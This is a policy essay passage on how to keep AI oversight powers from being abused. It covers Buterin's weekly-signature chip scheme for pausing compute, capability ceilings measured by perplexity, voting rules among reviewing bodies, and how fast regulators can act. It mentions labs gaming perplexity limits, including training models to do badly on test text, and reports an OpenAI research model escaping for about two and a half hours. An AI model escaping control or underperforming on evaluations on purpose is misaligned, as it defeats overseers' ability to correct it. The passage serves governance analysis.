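Officials can break a rule of equal treatment, so some people would rather build equality into the hardware. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a way to do this in his essay *d/acc: one year later*. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm, and offered the hardware scheme in case something stronger proved necessary. It would work like this:

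1. Manufacturers fit every industrial-scale AI machine with a secure chip. Consumer devices do not get one.
2. Once a week, three international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only its owner can produce but any machine can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The secure chip looks for all three signatures. If it finds them, the machine runs for another week. If any is missing, the machine stops.
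4. The signatures don't refer to any particular machine, so those that keep a data centre running in Texas work equally well in Shanghai.

The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI seems close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin thought this would give people time to prepare, and that having the option would do little harm to developers until somebody used it.

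The last step prevents favouritism. In the earlier example with three developers, an overseer could put its ally in front by refusing the two better models. Buterin's chips prevent this because any signature that keeps the ally's machines running also keeps its rivals' machines running, so the overseer can stop all three or none. For the same reason, it cannot keep one company switched off until that company agrees to build something.

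If the three bodies worked together, they could withhold the signatures from the public and send them privately to one company, whose machines would then be the only ones running. To close this loophole, Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can copy. The company's rivals could then use the signatures too.

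Under a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, chips would need a valid "operating license" to work, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If officials can issue a licence for each machine or owner, the power is far more practical because they can shut down one dangerous data centre and leave the rest alone, but they can also use it to shut down a critic's data centre.

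Buterin's scheme lacks that precision. If one company were training a dangerous model on 2% of the world's industrial AI machines, withholding the signatures would stop that run, but it would also stop the other 98% of machines, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. The signing bodies would hardly ever do this because of one careless developer, so the scheme is of little use against the more ordinary dangers a regulator has to handle.

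It also does not prevent every kind of abuse. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one body could threaten to stop the whole industry unless governments gave it money or political concessions, though it could not favour a particular company in this way. A technical failure might do as much damage, because a lost key would stop every machine within a week.

The scheme also works only if nearly every large machine has the secure chip. Machines built before the rule would lack it, and armies would ask for exemptions. Buterin argued that random inspections could check the hardware, and that exemptions would be harder to arrange than under a law ordering companies to shut down. That is probably right, but a government that hid a large stock of unmodified machines would gain enormously from a pause, because it would be running them while everybody else had stopped.

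### A ceiling on capability

A fixed limit on how capable a model may be would also leave officials less to decide. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

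Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

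This is attractive as a protection against abuse because anyone with the model and the test text can calculate the number, and it is the same whether the developer is the president's friend or his critic. The number does not specify what the model is for or who may use it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

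These objections seem right to me. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting the next word, and a company that had reached the limit would naturally put its effort there. It could also train a model to do badly on the kind of text that appears in the test. Either tactic would leave a model more dangerous than its score suggests. A limit based on several tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to game, but somebody would have to choose the tests and decide how much each counts.

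Even with a perfect measure, a ceiling would not affect companies equally. If three companies' models score 100, 90 and 60, a ceiling of 90 stops only the leading company and gives the others time to catch up. An overseer who wanted to hurt the leader could choose that number and call it a general rule. Setting the ceiling before anyone knows who will reach it first makes this harder, which is a reason to agree on limits early.

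Altman and Brockman's limits also have to change over time, which brings discretion back. Whoever decides that a company's safeguards are adequate could demand other things in return for approval, just as an official who grants licences could. If the laboratories judge one another, they have a commercial reason to keep a rival waiting. A fixed ceiling would avoid this, but people would have to know the safe level in advance and would lose the benefits of any model above it that later proved safe.

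Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Companies would still decide what to build. But if officials can demand a different limit from each company, they can decide which company comes out ahead, so a common limit for all comparable developers would be much safer.

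### Consent to permit and consent to block

Giving the power to several bodies may help prevent abuse, but the effect depends on what they have to agree about. Any one of them can stop a model if all must consent before it goes ahead, but if they must all agree to block it, any one of them can let it through.

Suppose three bodies review each model independently. Each body has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model and a 10% chance of missing the danger in an unsafe one.

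| Rule | Safe model refused | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to permit | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two out of three decide | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Under the strictest rule, a safe model gets through only if nobody makes a mistake, which happens 0.9³ or 72.9% of the time. A dangerous one gets through only if all three miss the problem. Under the last rule, a dangerous model is blocked only if nobody makes a mistake, which again happens 72.9% of the time, and a safe one is blocked only if all three wrongly reject it.

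The same arithmetic applies to dishonest officials. If all three bodies must consent to permit a model, a corrupt official in one of them can hold up a critic's model. Each body can also demand something in return for its consent, so a developer might have to satisfy three sets of demands. If all three must consent to block a model, such threats are nearly worthless, because the official would have to persuade the other two bodies to join in. But that official could then approve a friend's dangerous model without the other two bodies, whereas the first rule would require all three to cooperate.

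The better rule depends on which mistake would be worse. Consent to permit suits a few activities where a single error could be catastrophic and hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Consent to block is preferable for ordinary releases, where a recall is still possible and political abuse is a serious worry. Buterin's chips use consent to permit, since all three bodies must sign every week. That makes a pause easy to start and leaves the all-or-none rule as the only safeguard against favouritism.

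Neither House bill requires a second body's consent for anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither can block its order. Requiring their consent would add little protection, because all of these officials work for the same president.

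The two kinds of consent can also apply at different times. One official could block a model for two weeks, but a second body, such as a court or a bipartisan commission, would have to agree before the block could continue. This would let an honest official act at once and limit a dishonest one acting alone to two weeks of pressure. Even two weeks can be expensive for a developer, so the law would also need a rule against repeating the order on the same facts, like the FRONTIER Act's rule for provisional orders.

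### Do tight rules make an overseer too slow?

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe will find these paperwork requirements alarming, because a model could copy itself or attack a power grid while lawyers argued over the wording of a finding.

However, most of the safeguards don't delay the first decision, because publication of the order, court review and expiry all come after it. A warning to the company, a prior hearing and a second body's consent can delay it, but a law can suspend these requirements in an emergency. A FRONTIER Act order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and the secretary can skip the warning by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow one.

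Even an official with no rules to follow would be too slow to stop the fastest dangers. OpenAI's research model was active for about two and a half hours after it escaped in September 2026, and nobody in government could have diagnosed the problem and sent an order much sooner. In such cases it is more useful to make companies able to stop their own systems, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. Officials could then take more time to decide whether the model may run again.

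Expiry dates carry a more serious risk. Suppose an agency has blocked six dangerous models but has enough staff to reassess only four before the orders expire. The other two can go back on sale without anyone deciding that they are safe, as new drugs could under the 1938 law. Allowing a judge to extend an order for a few weeks would help, but the agency mostly needs enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, points out that the new under secretary has many duties and that the required regulations are due within 180 days.

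Precise criteria can also leave out a danger that nobody foresaw. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophes covers weapons, crimes and loss of control. It would probably not cover a model that was extremely good at persuading people to give its owner political power. Legislators could add a general ground for blocking and keep such blocks short to limit the damage. The FRONTIER Act similarly ties the length of a block to the evidence, allowing up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement and up to 90 on a full finding.

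Tight rules may also take effect later than the power they are supposed to limit. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If those include the safety standards, then for a year and a half the secretary could decide which models to stop with no published standard for companies or judges to use.
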